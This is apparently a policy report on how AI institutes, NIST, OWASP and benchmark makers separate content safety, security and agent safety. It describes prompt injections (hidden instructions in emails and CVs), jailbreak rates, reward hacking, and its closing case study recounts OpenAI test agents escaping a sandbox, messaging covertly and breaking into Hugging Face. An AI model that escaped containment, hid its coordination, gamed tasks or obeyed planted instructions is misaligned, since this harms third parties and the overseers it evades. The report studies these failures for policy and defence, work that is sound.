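| **Added or stressed** | Criminal misuse, and closer work with defence and security agencies | Comparisons with rival countries' AI, and resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

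The American center has since changed its name again. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

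Both governments use "security" differently from the people who protect the office assistant's passwords. Kyle and Lutnick mostly meant protecting the country from what people might do with a model. A chatbot can give someone working instructions for a nerve agent without being attacked, and Li and Zhao would call the result a content harm. Yet chemical weapons are on both institutes' lists. Child abuse images are also content, and Britain gave them more attention after the renaming. So the institutes kept the parts of content safety on which nearly everyone agrees.

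### The case for a narrow remit

Some judgements about content are also judgements about speech. Suppose a public institute tests whether a model's answers about immigration are biased. It has to decide what an unbiased answer would be, and developers that want a good result have a reason to train their models to give that answer. A government body would then be influencing what millions of people read on a political subject, even if nobody has to follow its advice. This makes Lutnick's complaint about censorship easier to understand, although he gave no example of the old institute censoring anything.

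Testers are less likely to disagree about the results when they measure attacks. To test whether an AI office assistant obeys strangers, they can send it 1,000 emails with hidden instructions to share the customer list, then count how often it does. Testers should get the same count even if they disagree about political issues such as immigration.

That count does depend on who designs the attacks. In January 2025, the American institute, still under its old name, published a test of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while the best new attack that testers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Neither figure involves a political opinion, but a developer could honestly publish either.

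Governments also know things that private testers don't. Britain's institute works with the defence laboratory to assess whether models have scientific abilities with civilian and military uses. A university could test a chatbot for rudeness as well as a ministry could, but it probably couldn't get the classified knowledge needed to judge how useful an answer about nerve agents would be.

A narrow remit may also help an institute survive. Soon after the British change, Axios reported in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that the American institute might soon lose staff. Four months later, the institute had a new name but kept most of its testing work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and credited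 support from both parties. That support would have been harder to keep if the institute had tested for political bias.

However, testable security and contestable content are less distinct than this argument requires. One of the center's "demonstrable" risks is biological weapons, which testers study by measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. NIST is still collecting comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Many content judgements, on the other hand, are simple matters of fact, such as whether a supplier's director has a fraud conviction.

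The American center also still judges political content. Its tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' AI. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it reported that they echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That may be useful to know, but somebody had to decide which narratives were misleading. If the center can judge Chinese models this way, it could judge American ones by the same method, so its reason for not doing so must be political or legal.

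### What the critics expect to lose

Critics of the British change worried first about bias. Kyle did assign work on bias to someone else in his letter, but supporting new ways to reduce bias isn't the same as testing a model for it before release.

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to rank job applicants. One applicant hides the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. The assistant also gives lower marks to applicants with Spanish surnames, though no one told it to. An institute that works only on security has good reason to study the hidden text, but it could ignore the surname bias. Discrimination law would still apply to the employer, but an applicant usually sees only a rejection and would have trouble discovering the pattern. A public tester could find it by submitting the same CV under different names.

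Hogarth's account suggests that Britain lost less than this example implies, because an institute that had always concentrated on security can't have done much testing for bias. The renaming may mainly have ended the chance that it would do more.

Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that anyone can separate the two kinds of work. He told Axios that people can't simply sort problems into a "bias side" and a "content side". He feared that the public would see all AI safety as censorship, even though AI safety also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He also doubted that renaming the institutes would matter much, because he thought earlier policy had been largely ineffective.

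To find out whether a jailbreak works, a tester must decide whether the resulting text is harmful, so every jailbreak test needs a content standard. An institute can avoid controversy by testing only for weapons and hacking, but a developer could then add strong filters for those subjects, get a good result, and leave its model easy to jailbreak on everything else. The institute would be more likely to notice this if it also tested a few other subjects that people of different politics agree about.

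AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the new partners. In its statement on the British renaming, it took the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence and national security, where the models' security weaknesses could become a threat. This worry about independence is reasonable, because a government that wants to use a model may be less keen to publish its faults.

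Carvao (2025) criticized the American change more broadly in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*. He saw a move away from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable, and towards speed and competition with other countries. The center's task list partly supports his view, since it now includes defending American companies against foreign rules. It is awkward for one small office to look for faults in American models while also promoting them abroad.

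### How NIST drew the line for agents

The center's request for information on agent security, published on 8 January 2026, shows what a security remit covers in practice. NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots, including those that look up documents before answering, unless they are set up to act autonomously. It also excluded ordinary software flaws, such as faulty login systems, and the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

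That left three kinds of risk. The first was an attack through the data a model learns from or what it reads later, as with the email to the office assistant. The second was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour someone deliberately builds into a model. The third was a model that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's examples were misaligned objectives and "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted.

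| Case | Inside the request? |
|---|---|
| The assistant writes a false letter about a supplier's director | Probably not, because the harm is in the text |
| The assistant deletes live customer accounts by mistake | Probably, because the company loses accurate records |
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant send out the customer list | Yes |
| An employee orders an agent to break into a competitor's network | No, because this is misuse for a cyberattack |
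| An agent breaks into a stranger's network without being asked | Probably, if the model is pursuing a misaligned objective |

The last two rows could involve the same commands and do the same damage. The only difference is that in one of them a person wanted the break-in. NIST put the agent's unprompted break-in under security and left the employee's out. Lin and colleagues also divide cases by intent, but they would call the employee's attack a security problem and the agent's unprompted one a safety problem.

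NIST left misuse out of its request because it was already drafting separate guidance for developers on the subject, including the use of agents in cyberattacks. The exclusion limits one project and doesn't mean developers can ignore misuse. Still, someone who read only the request could conclude that the government was concerned with hijacked agents but not with agents that follow a criminal's instructions.

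Including uncompromised models was the more important choice. It let a center without "safety" in its name study misalignment, one of the AI safety field's original subjects. The law NIST cited for the request also helped, because it covers research on AI systems' "safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". The center also asked about remedies that have little to do with attackers, such as how well companies can undo an agent's unwanted actions, as in the PocketOS case.

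The test of confidentiality, integrity and availability misses some harmful mistakes, though. Suppose the office assistant misreads a request for four chairs and orders 400. The company has lost only money. Its accounts correctly record the order, nobody has seen them without permission, and everyone can still open them. A security specialist might stretch "integrity" to cover an unauthorised purchase, but the word would then cover nearly anything an agent does wrong.

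*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in May as AI 800-5, summarizes the replies. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that concern about these threats slows adoption, and that familiar cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. NIST had asked them about security, so their agreement isn't evidence that security is the right category for everything an agent does wrong.

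### Security controls for agents

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through "overlays". An overlay selects the controls that suit a particular technology, changes them where necessary and fills in details. The catalogue already includes least privilege. For the office assistant, an overlay might make that rule specific, for example by requiring each task to have its own credential, which expires when the task ends.

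NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, both kinds of system make decisions and act with limited human supervision, but the agents in a group also work together. This coordination makes the distinction useful. If one agent reads the company's mail and another manages its database, each may have sensible permissions even though together they can do things neither could do alone.

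All five overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Such controls would have limited the account deletions and the theft of the list, but they would have done less about the 400 chairs. Progress has also been slow. NIST published its plan in August 2025, but its project page, as updated in October 2026, listed only one draft, an outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications.

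The overlays will be voluntary for most companies, but their limits could still matter in court. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect published NIST standards to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to appear in government contracts and insurance policies. A vendor whose agent ordered 400 chairs might then argue that it had applied every control NIST recommended.

### Where content went

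Legislators and courts have taken over much of the work on harmful content, addressing one harm at a time. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces that duty.

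The Act covers publication, so it treats chatbots unevenly. If a chatbot posts a fake nude image on a social network, the network must remove it on request. If the chatbot gives the image privately to the user who asked for it, nobody has published anything yet. A standalone chatbot probably doesn't have the removal duty either, because that duty applies to services that mainly host users' posts. The EU's new ban applies earlier, to the provider of the tool that makes the image.

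California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

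These duties depend on who is reading as well as on the text, but Li and Zhao's definition of content harm doesn't account for the reader. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's internal work, so it doesn't cover the office assistant. It is harder to say whether the law covers a general chatbot that people use for companionship as well as homework.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for social networks and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it provides pornography. A chatbot that only talked privately with one person could meet none of these conditions. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

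None of these laws replaces a public tester. The FTC, Ofcom and the courts can act against particular harms, usually once somebody has complained, but they don't routinely examine a new model before millions of people use it. The three laws also leave gaps, and none of them would help the director falsely accused of fraud or the job applicant with the Spanish surname.

### Who is left with harm that has no attacker?

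Content has several regulators, and attacks have security agencies. An agent that does harm on its own has a less obvious home.

Britain's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, can study such agents. Its stated mission is to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", which covers risks that don't involve an attacker, and it investigated how Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its test. But it is a research body and wouldn't investigate a company's deleted customer list. The data protection regulator might, but only because the list contains personal data.

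American rules for reporting incidents fit even less well. The federal law on information security defines an incident partly as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority". But the office assistant's credential allowed it to delete all the accounts, even those the employee didn't intend to delete. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that this law and NIST's guide to incident response don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The law also counts violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies as incidents, so a well-written policy could make it cover some of these cases. However, the law applies to federal agencies, and most office assistants are used elsewhere.

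NIST has started to work on this. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 presentation, Raunak and Cihon (2026) took up a White House request to add AI to existing incident response plans. NIST also planned a workshop to consider incidents "beyond cybersecurity". For a NIST audience, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, listed both intentional and unintentional incidents under the single heading "AI incident". The intentional ones included backdoors and data poisoning, and the unintentional ones included unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error. A response team that used this scheme would have to handle the deletion, and perhaps the biased job rankings too.

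NIST has also announced key practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate models. These should be useful for cases like the Mythos 5 test, but they don't cover incidents that occur after customers start using the product.

In October 2026, President Trump announced a White House task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told AI companies to report rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

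The visa applications were a problem because a model in testing had sent them to a real government office, though filing an application isn't an attack. So an agent-safety failure prompted the task force's first action, and an intelligence chief and a consumer-protection official now share responsibility for the response. That arrangement may work well enough for the largest developers, but the director of national intelligence seems unlikely to take an interest in 300 duplicate customers.

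The government has also asked companies to do some of the checking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message as "police yourselves".

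The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee hold a first review by then. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

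Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check, and each company will write its own standards. The word "safety" has also returned, a year and a half after the US government removed it from the name of its public tester, but it now refers to teams inside the companies. Those teams will know far more about the models than an outsider could, but they will also work for the people whose product they might have to delay, which is a good reason to have a public tester as well.

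### How to tell whether the division works

To test whether narrow institutes leave harmful gaps, an independent reviewer could take every serious AI failure reported in Britain and the United States in a year and identify which public body, if any, had both the duty and the power to examine it. If nearly every failure had such a body, the institutes would be doing no harm by leaving some subjects alone. If failures like the deletion repeatedly had none, some public body would need a wider remit. The reviewer should also look for failures that two bodies each left to the other.

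Researchers could also test the claim that attacks are easier to judge than content. They could ask people with very different politics to judge records of attempted hijackings and model outputs on weapons, defamation, suicide and immigration. If the judges agreed about defamation as often as they did about hijackings, an institute could test models for defamation without taking a political side. The judges would probably disagree most about immigration, which would give a public institute a good reason to leave that subject alone.

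The effect of the renamings on the models would be harder to measure. Researchers could run the same tests on models released before and after 2025, and check whether the models improved more on the harms the institutes still study than on those they don't. Faster improvement on weapons tests than on bias tests would fit the critics' fears. But developers have their own reasons to worry more about weapons, so the institutes might have had little to do with it. The comparison would be more convincing if one country's institute resumed bias testing and the other's didn't, and developers gave each institute different models to test.

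Until someone has done this work, it seems reasonable for a public institute to avoid contested political judgements. The case for also leaving out agents that do harm without an attacker looks weak, because people of any party can agree that an assistant shouldn't delete customers' accounts, and testers can count how often it does.

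## How industry standards and tests draw the lines

Most companies can't test an AI assistant thoroughly before they buy one, so they rely on standards and other people's published results. Suppose the company with the office assistant is choosing between two replacements, and both vendors advertise that theirs has passed independent safety tests. The company and a regulator would both need to know how often each assistant writes harmful text, how often it exceeds its permissions when nobody is attacking, and how often an attacker can take control of it. They can't learn any of this from the word "passed", and some well-known standards and tests aren't much clearer.

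### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, an open-source community known for ranking website security flaws, publishes one top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. More than 100 experts helped draw up the agent list (OWASP, 2025). The newest edition of the application list, published in August, also draws on research into thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

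The entries in the two lists don't support using one for content safety and the other for agent safety. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a paper on agent design, interprets the existence of two lists as recognition that producing content and taking actions are different kinds of risk. The table matches the entries roughly by subject, using the application entries reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

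| Subject | Application list | Agent list |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| Too much power | Excessive agency | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Suppliers | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Corrupted information | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning |
| Output that other software runs | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
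| No close match | Sensitive information disclosure; misinformation; hidden context exposure; unbounded consumption | Insecure communication between agents; cascading failures; exploitation of human trust; rogue agents |

The lists share five subjects but name each one differently. Most of the agent list's additions concern how agents deal with one another or with people who trust them. An attacker could forge a message from one agent to another, or one agent's error could spread through a chain of agents. An agent might also persuade an employee to approve something harmful, defeating the approval step that protects the customer database. The list also includes rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose.

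Fokou also attributes to the agent list a principle of "least agency", under which an agent has to earn its autonomy. Least privilege limits what the office assistant can access, and least agency would also limit how much it can decide on its own.

OWASP calls the entries on both lists security risks, but some of them need no attacker. One is excessive agency, which describes the credential that let the office assistant delete any record. It has risen from sixth place to third on the application list. In a September announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. Misinformation, by contrast, is a problem with text. But neither list has an entry for weapons instructions or abuse images, so both omit much of content safety.

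Vendors also read the agent list as covering accidents. Security company Cycode's guide *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* introduces the list with an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and a case in which a coding agent deleted a live database without any attacker involved.

OWASP therefore separates two kinds of product more than two kinds of problem. That suits engineers, who know which product they are building and want a checklist for it. It is less useful to buyers, who can't tell what a vendor tested from the claim that it "tested against the OWASP Top 10". Even a result for prompt injection alone would be ambiguous, because OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection and the vendor may have tested only jailbreaks.

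OWASP has also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, meant to extend its advice to enforcement while an agent is running. Steve Wilson, who founded the application list, wants controls that assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". Such controls work like the outside checks on tool calls that Li and Zhao recommend. A buyer could infer from a vendor's compliance with the standard that limits exist, but would still need a test to find out how often the assistant reaches them.

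### Tests that keep the scores apart

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes AILuminate, a test of content hazards. The first full version, released in December 2024, sends a system thousands of written prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm, privacy and defamation. Other models check whether each reply breaks the rules for the prompt's category.

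MLCommons gives a system one of five grades based on its share of bad replies, mostly by comparing that share with the share for a reference system built from small open-weight models. A system is graded "good" if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share. If the reference system gave bad replies to 2% of prompts, "good" would mean 1% to 3%. The top grade, "excellent", requires fewer than one bad reply in 1,000.

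A buyer can easily tell what an AILuminate grade covers. Defamation is one of the categories, so the grade is relevant to the false letter about the supplier's director, but it doesn't cover the deleted accounts. A model that refused in its reply would pass whatever it had done with its tools, so the grade would also miss the mismatch between replies and tool use that Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP benchmark measures.

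MLCommons has since added a separate jailbreak test, which compares a system's results on plain prompts with its results under attack. The comparison distinguishes a model that was never trained to refuse something from one whose refusals are easy to defeat. MLCommons also announced in 2025 that it was working with AI companies on a reliability standard for agents. Until buyers have results from such a standard, they shouldn't use a content grade to choose an assistant that can delete records.

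Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the broader *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks across nine risk areas, including harmful content, security, data protection and loss of control. Each benchmark has its own score, so readers don't have to work out what a combined score includes.

The benchmark closest to agent safety measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios, which run in 11 simulated environments with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

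Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. The estimates are imprecise, so small differences mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

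The cheating rate covers only part of agent safety. Faisal explains that cheating can mean tampering with the software that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. Crossing a boundary is close to exceeding granted authority, but an agent can tamper with a score using only the access it was granted. The benchmark could also miss honest mistakes, such as confusing two customers named Maria Santos.

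The tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks measure something else again, which is the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. Like other jailbreak tests, they combine content safety and security. Gray Swan published these results for three models released in November:

| Model | Chemical jailbreak succeeds | Biological jailbreak succeeds | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
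| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the order changes when attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that benchmark, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A single averaged safety score would hide these differences. A company whose assistant reads strangers' email could reasonably choose a different model from a company whose assistant only tidies its own files.

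The percentages aren't directly comparable, either, because more attempts give an attacker a better chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 15 attempts, Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% for a single chemical jailbreak would become about 59%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% would become about 19%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some tricks fail for the same reason, so these figures only illustrate the effect of repeated attempts.

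Faisal gives a figure of 94.3% for hidden-instruction attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL over 15 attempts. If this is the chance that at least one attempt works, the same formula gives a chance of about 17% for a single attempt. That is still a poor result, but a buyer who compared 94.3% with another model's single-attempt score would greatly overestimate the difference between the models.

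Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them and inflate their scores as easily. But this also means outsiders can't judge for themselves whether each case counts as cheating. The company publishes results for each environment, which helps a little. It says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

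### Where the categories merge

NVIDIA's November 2025 framework, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, starts by defining safety and security separately. Safety covers undesirable behaviour such as harmful content, bias and invented facts, while security covers adversarial threats. It then treats security as part of safety, and by the end of its second chapter it uses the two words interchangeably.

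The researchers, eight from NVIDIA and three from the security company Lakera, examine security by asking what happens to the user. They do this because the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities rates the severity of a flaw in a piece of software, but an apparently minor flaw in one part of an agent can do serious harm several steps later. For example, a tool that accepts text from an unknown website may look harmless until the agent uses that text to decide where to send money.

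The researchers tried the method on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which gathers information and writes reports. In an isolated copy of the system, an attacking program plants hostile content, such as a document with hidden instructions. An evaluating program then follows the effects through the assistant's later steps, checking, for example, whether it picks the wrong tool or gives a tool unsafe settings. Once the researchers know the weak points, a defending program adds protection there, such as narrower permissions or a filter on incoming text.

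The evaluating program combines fixed rules with several model judges and human review, because the researchers found that a single model judge was sometimes wrong. They left a fourth program, which would oversee the whole system, for later work.

The researchers report that this process uncovered new risks, which they then reduced. They also released 10,796 recorded runs, so that others can examine the attacks and defences:

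| Type of run | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Security attacks | 2,596 | 2,600 |
| Content-safety attacks | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The other 1,200 runs are 800 more attacks and 400 ordinary tasks. Although the terms are used loosely, a reader can still tell attacks on the system from attempts to make it produce harmful text. But the "safety" runs are mostly attacks too. Fewer than 4% of all the recorded runs had no attacker, so the data provide little evidence of how often the assistant exceeds its authority on its own.

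That is unfortunate, because the framework describes such failures well. In one example, a user asks an agent to "plan my day efficiently", and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work. A buyer who saw only the attack test results wouldn't know whether to expect this.

Unlike a published score, the recordings include the inputs, outputs and tool calls at each step, so another researcher could count the actions that exceeded the user's request. A loose definition matters less when the raw evidence is available, though few buyers would have time to examine it.

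NVIDIA's framework and OWASP's application list seem to disagree about prompt injection because they count risks differently. NVIDIA rates jailbreaks and prompt injection as "low impact", while OWASP ranks prompt injection first. But NVIDIA lists some possible consequences of an injection separately, and rates the takeover of an agent's permissions as "high impact". A regulator who compared only the two entries for prompt injection might think that NVIDIA considers hijacked agents a minor problem.

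Google's agent platform combines the categories in one product. *Safety (Responsible AI)*, part of Google Cloud's documentation for the platform, describes an option called "Gemini as a filter". A second, cheaper Gemini model classifies input from a user or tool, or the main model's output, as safe or unsafe under policies the customer writes. Those policies can cover content safety, agent misalignment and brand safety (keeping output consistent with a company's image). The same filter could reject a defamatory letter, a suspicious tool result or a recommendation of a competitor's product.

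One filter is convenient and may catch problems that fall between categories. But if it blocked 40 items yesterday, the company couldn't tell from that total whether employees were asking for abusive letters, strangers were sending malicious email or the assistant was making bad decisions. Each problem would need a different response from a different department. The company could have the filter record a category with every verdict, or run a separate check for each policy at extra cost.

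Model Armor, another Google product, similarly combines filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks with checks for harmful content, sensitive data and malware. A company can get most of its screening from one service, but would need separate figures for each check to know what the service stopped.

Google Cloud also uses "alignment risks" to mean irrelevant or inaccurate content, a definition most alignment researchers would find surprisingly narrow. Its platform documentation recommends testing for content safety, brand safety, relevance, bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack. The list doesn't include testing whether an agent's actions stay within what its user has permitted, even though customers build agents on the platform.

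Google handles permissions separately from its filters, through platform policies that security administrators use to govern an agent's interactions. It also has a separate guide to its security controls. It is sensible to separate filters that screen text from rules that limit access, but a customer who reads about a filter for "agent misalignment" might think it can replace those rules.

The documentation recommends the default settings only where a company expects no malicious input, so they don't suit an assistant that reads mail from strangers. It also warns that motivated attackers may get past instructions given to the model. The documentation explains what each tool is for, but not how well the Gemini filter handles any of the three problems, and it describes the filter's misses as "extremely rare" without giving a rate.

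### What developers publish about their agents

Buyers usually want results for a finished product, but these are scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, recording 45 facts about each from public documents and correspondence with developers. It found published safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30.

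Other counts from the AI Agent Index website show the same pattern:

| What developers had made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Testing by a third party | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report specific to the agent | 4 |

The general frameworks include the kind of document that Singhal criticises. They describe a company's plans and don't report how a particular assistant behaves.

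Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a vendor can cite the model developer's safety report, which may be thorough. But the developer can't have tested every vendor's choice of tools and credentials. A buyer might learn a good deal about refusals from the report, but very little about whether the finished assistant deletes more than it should.

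The level of supervision can also change between testing and use. The AI Agent Index found that on many business platforms, people closely direct an agent while they set it up, but events then trigger it to run without anyone involved. An email arriving at three in the morning could start the office assistant, for example. The buyer couldn't learn much about these unsupervised runs from a safety test of the supervised version.

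Conventional security certificates can also cause confusion. The index found that standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which deal with how a company protects its information, were more common than safety frameworks made for agents. These certificates are useful because they can cover things like who has access to customer data, but a vendor could hold both and still sell an assistant that follows instructions hidden in an email.

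The index measures disclosure, so its counts don't show how much testing companies do in private. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The counts are also nearly a year old, and developers may have published more since. Still, a buyer can't use tests that a vendor doesn't share, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

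A vendor could fill much of this gap with existing methods. It could test its assistant on plainly harmful requests, on ordinary tasks with more access than they require, and on the same tasks with instructions hidden in the material. It would publish the failure rate for each set, the permissions used, the number of attempts each attacker had and the share of ordinary tasks the assistant finished. Suppose the assistant failed on 1% of the harmful requests, 12% of the tasks with extra access and 3% of the tasks with hidden instructions. A company could reasonably use it to draft letters, but shouldn't let it clean up the customer database.

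## How the Hugging Face intrusion was classified

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Several groups then classified the break-in in different ways. Hugging Face treated it as a security incident, outside investigators studied it as misalignment, and California sued over unfair business practices and public nuisance.

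### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on this service. They also found ways to make it contact the internet for them.

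Some of the agents then searched Hugging Face for material about the test, although nobody had told them to. They got into its production systems by combining credentials they found publicly available online with previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, did the rest.

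### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to understand what was happening before the break-in. This timeline follows its own account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
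| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | It rebuilt the service, withdrew credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | | It resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | It didn't notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | It asked, as a Hugging Face customer, whether its own data was affected |
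| 19–21 July | A new alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | It stopped the tests, connected the two cases and disclosed its role |

The July repair was sensible as ordinary security work. It closed the route the agents had used but didn't address their tendency to look for another, and they were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt service came online.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But responders had already identified the board on 27 June. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, although OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Some people saw the behaviour and didn't treat it as a reason to stop, so the problem wasn't only that one department lacked information another had.

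### Why the agents did it

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment. The agents cheated to get a passing score, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

The test made the second pattern more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

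Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the task's set-up, copied the original and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. When it later tested the models with the instructions and surrounding software from one of its commercial products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also hadn't monitored the original tests with its software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but the first result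 is preliminary, and OpenAI improved the monitoring software after it knew what to look for.

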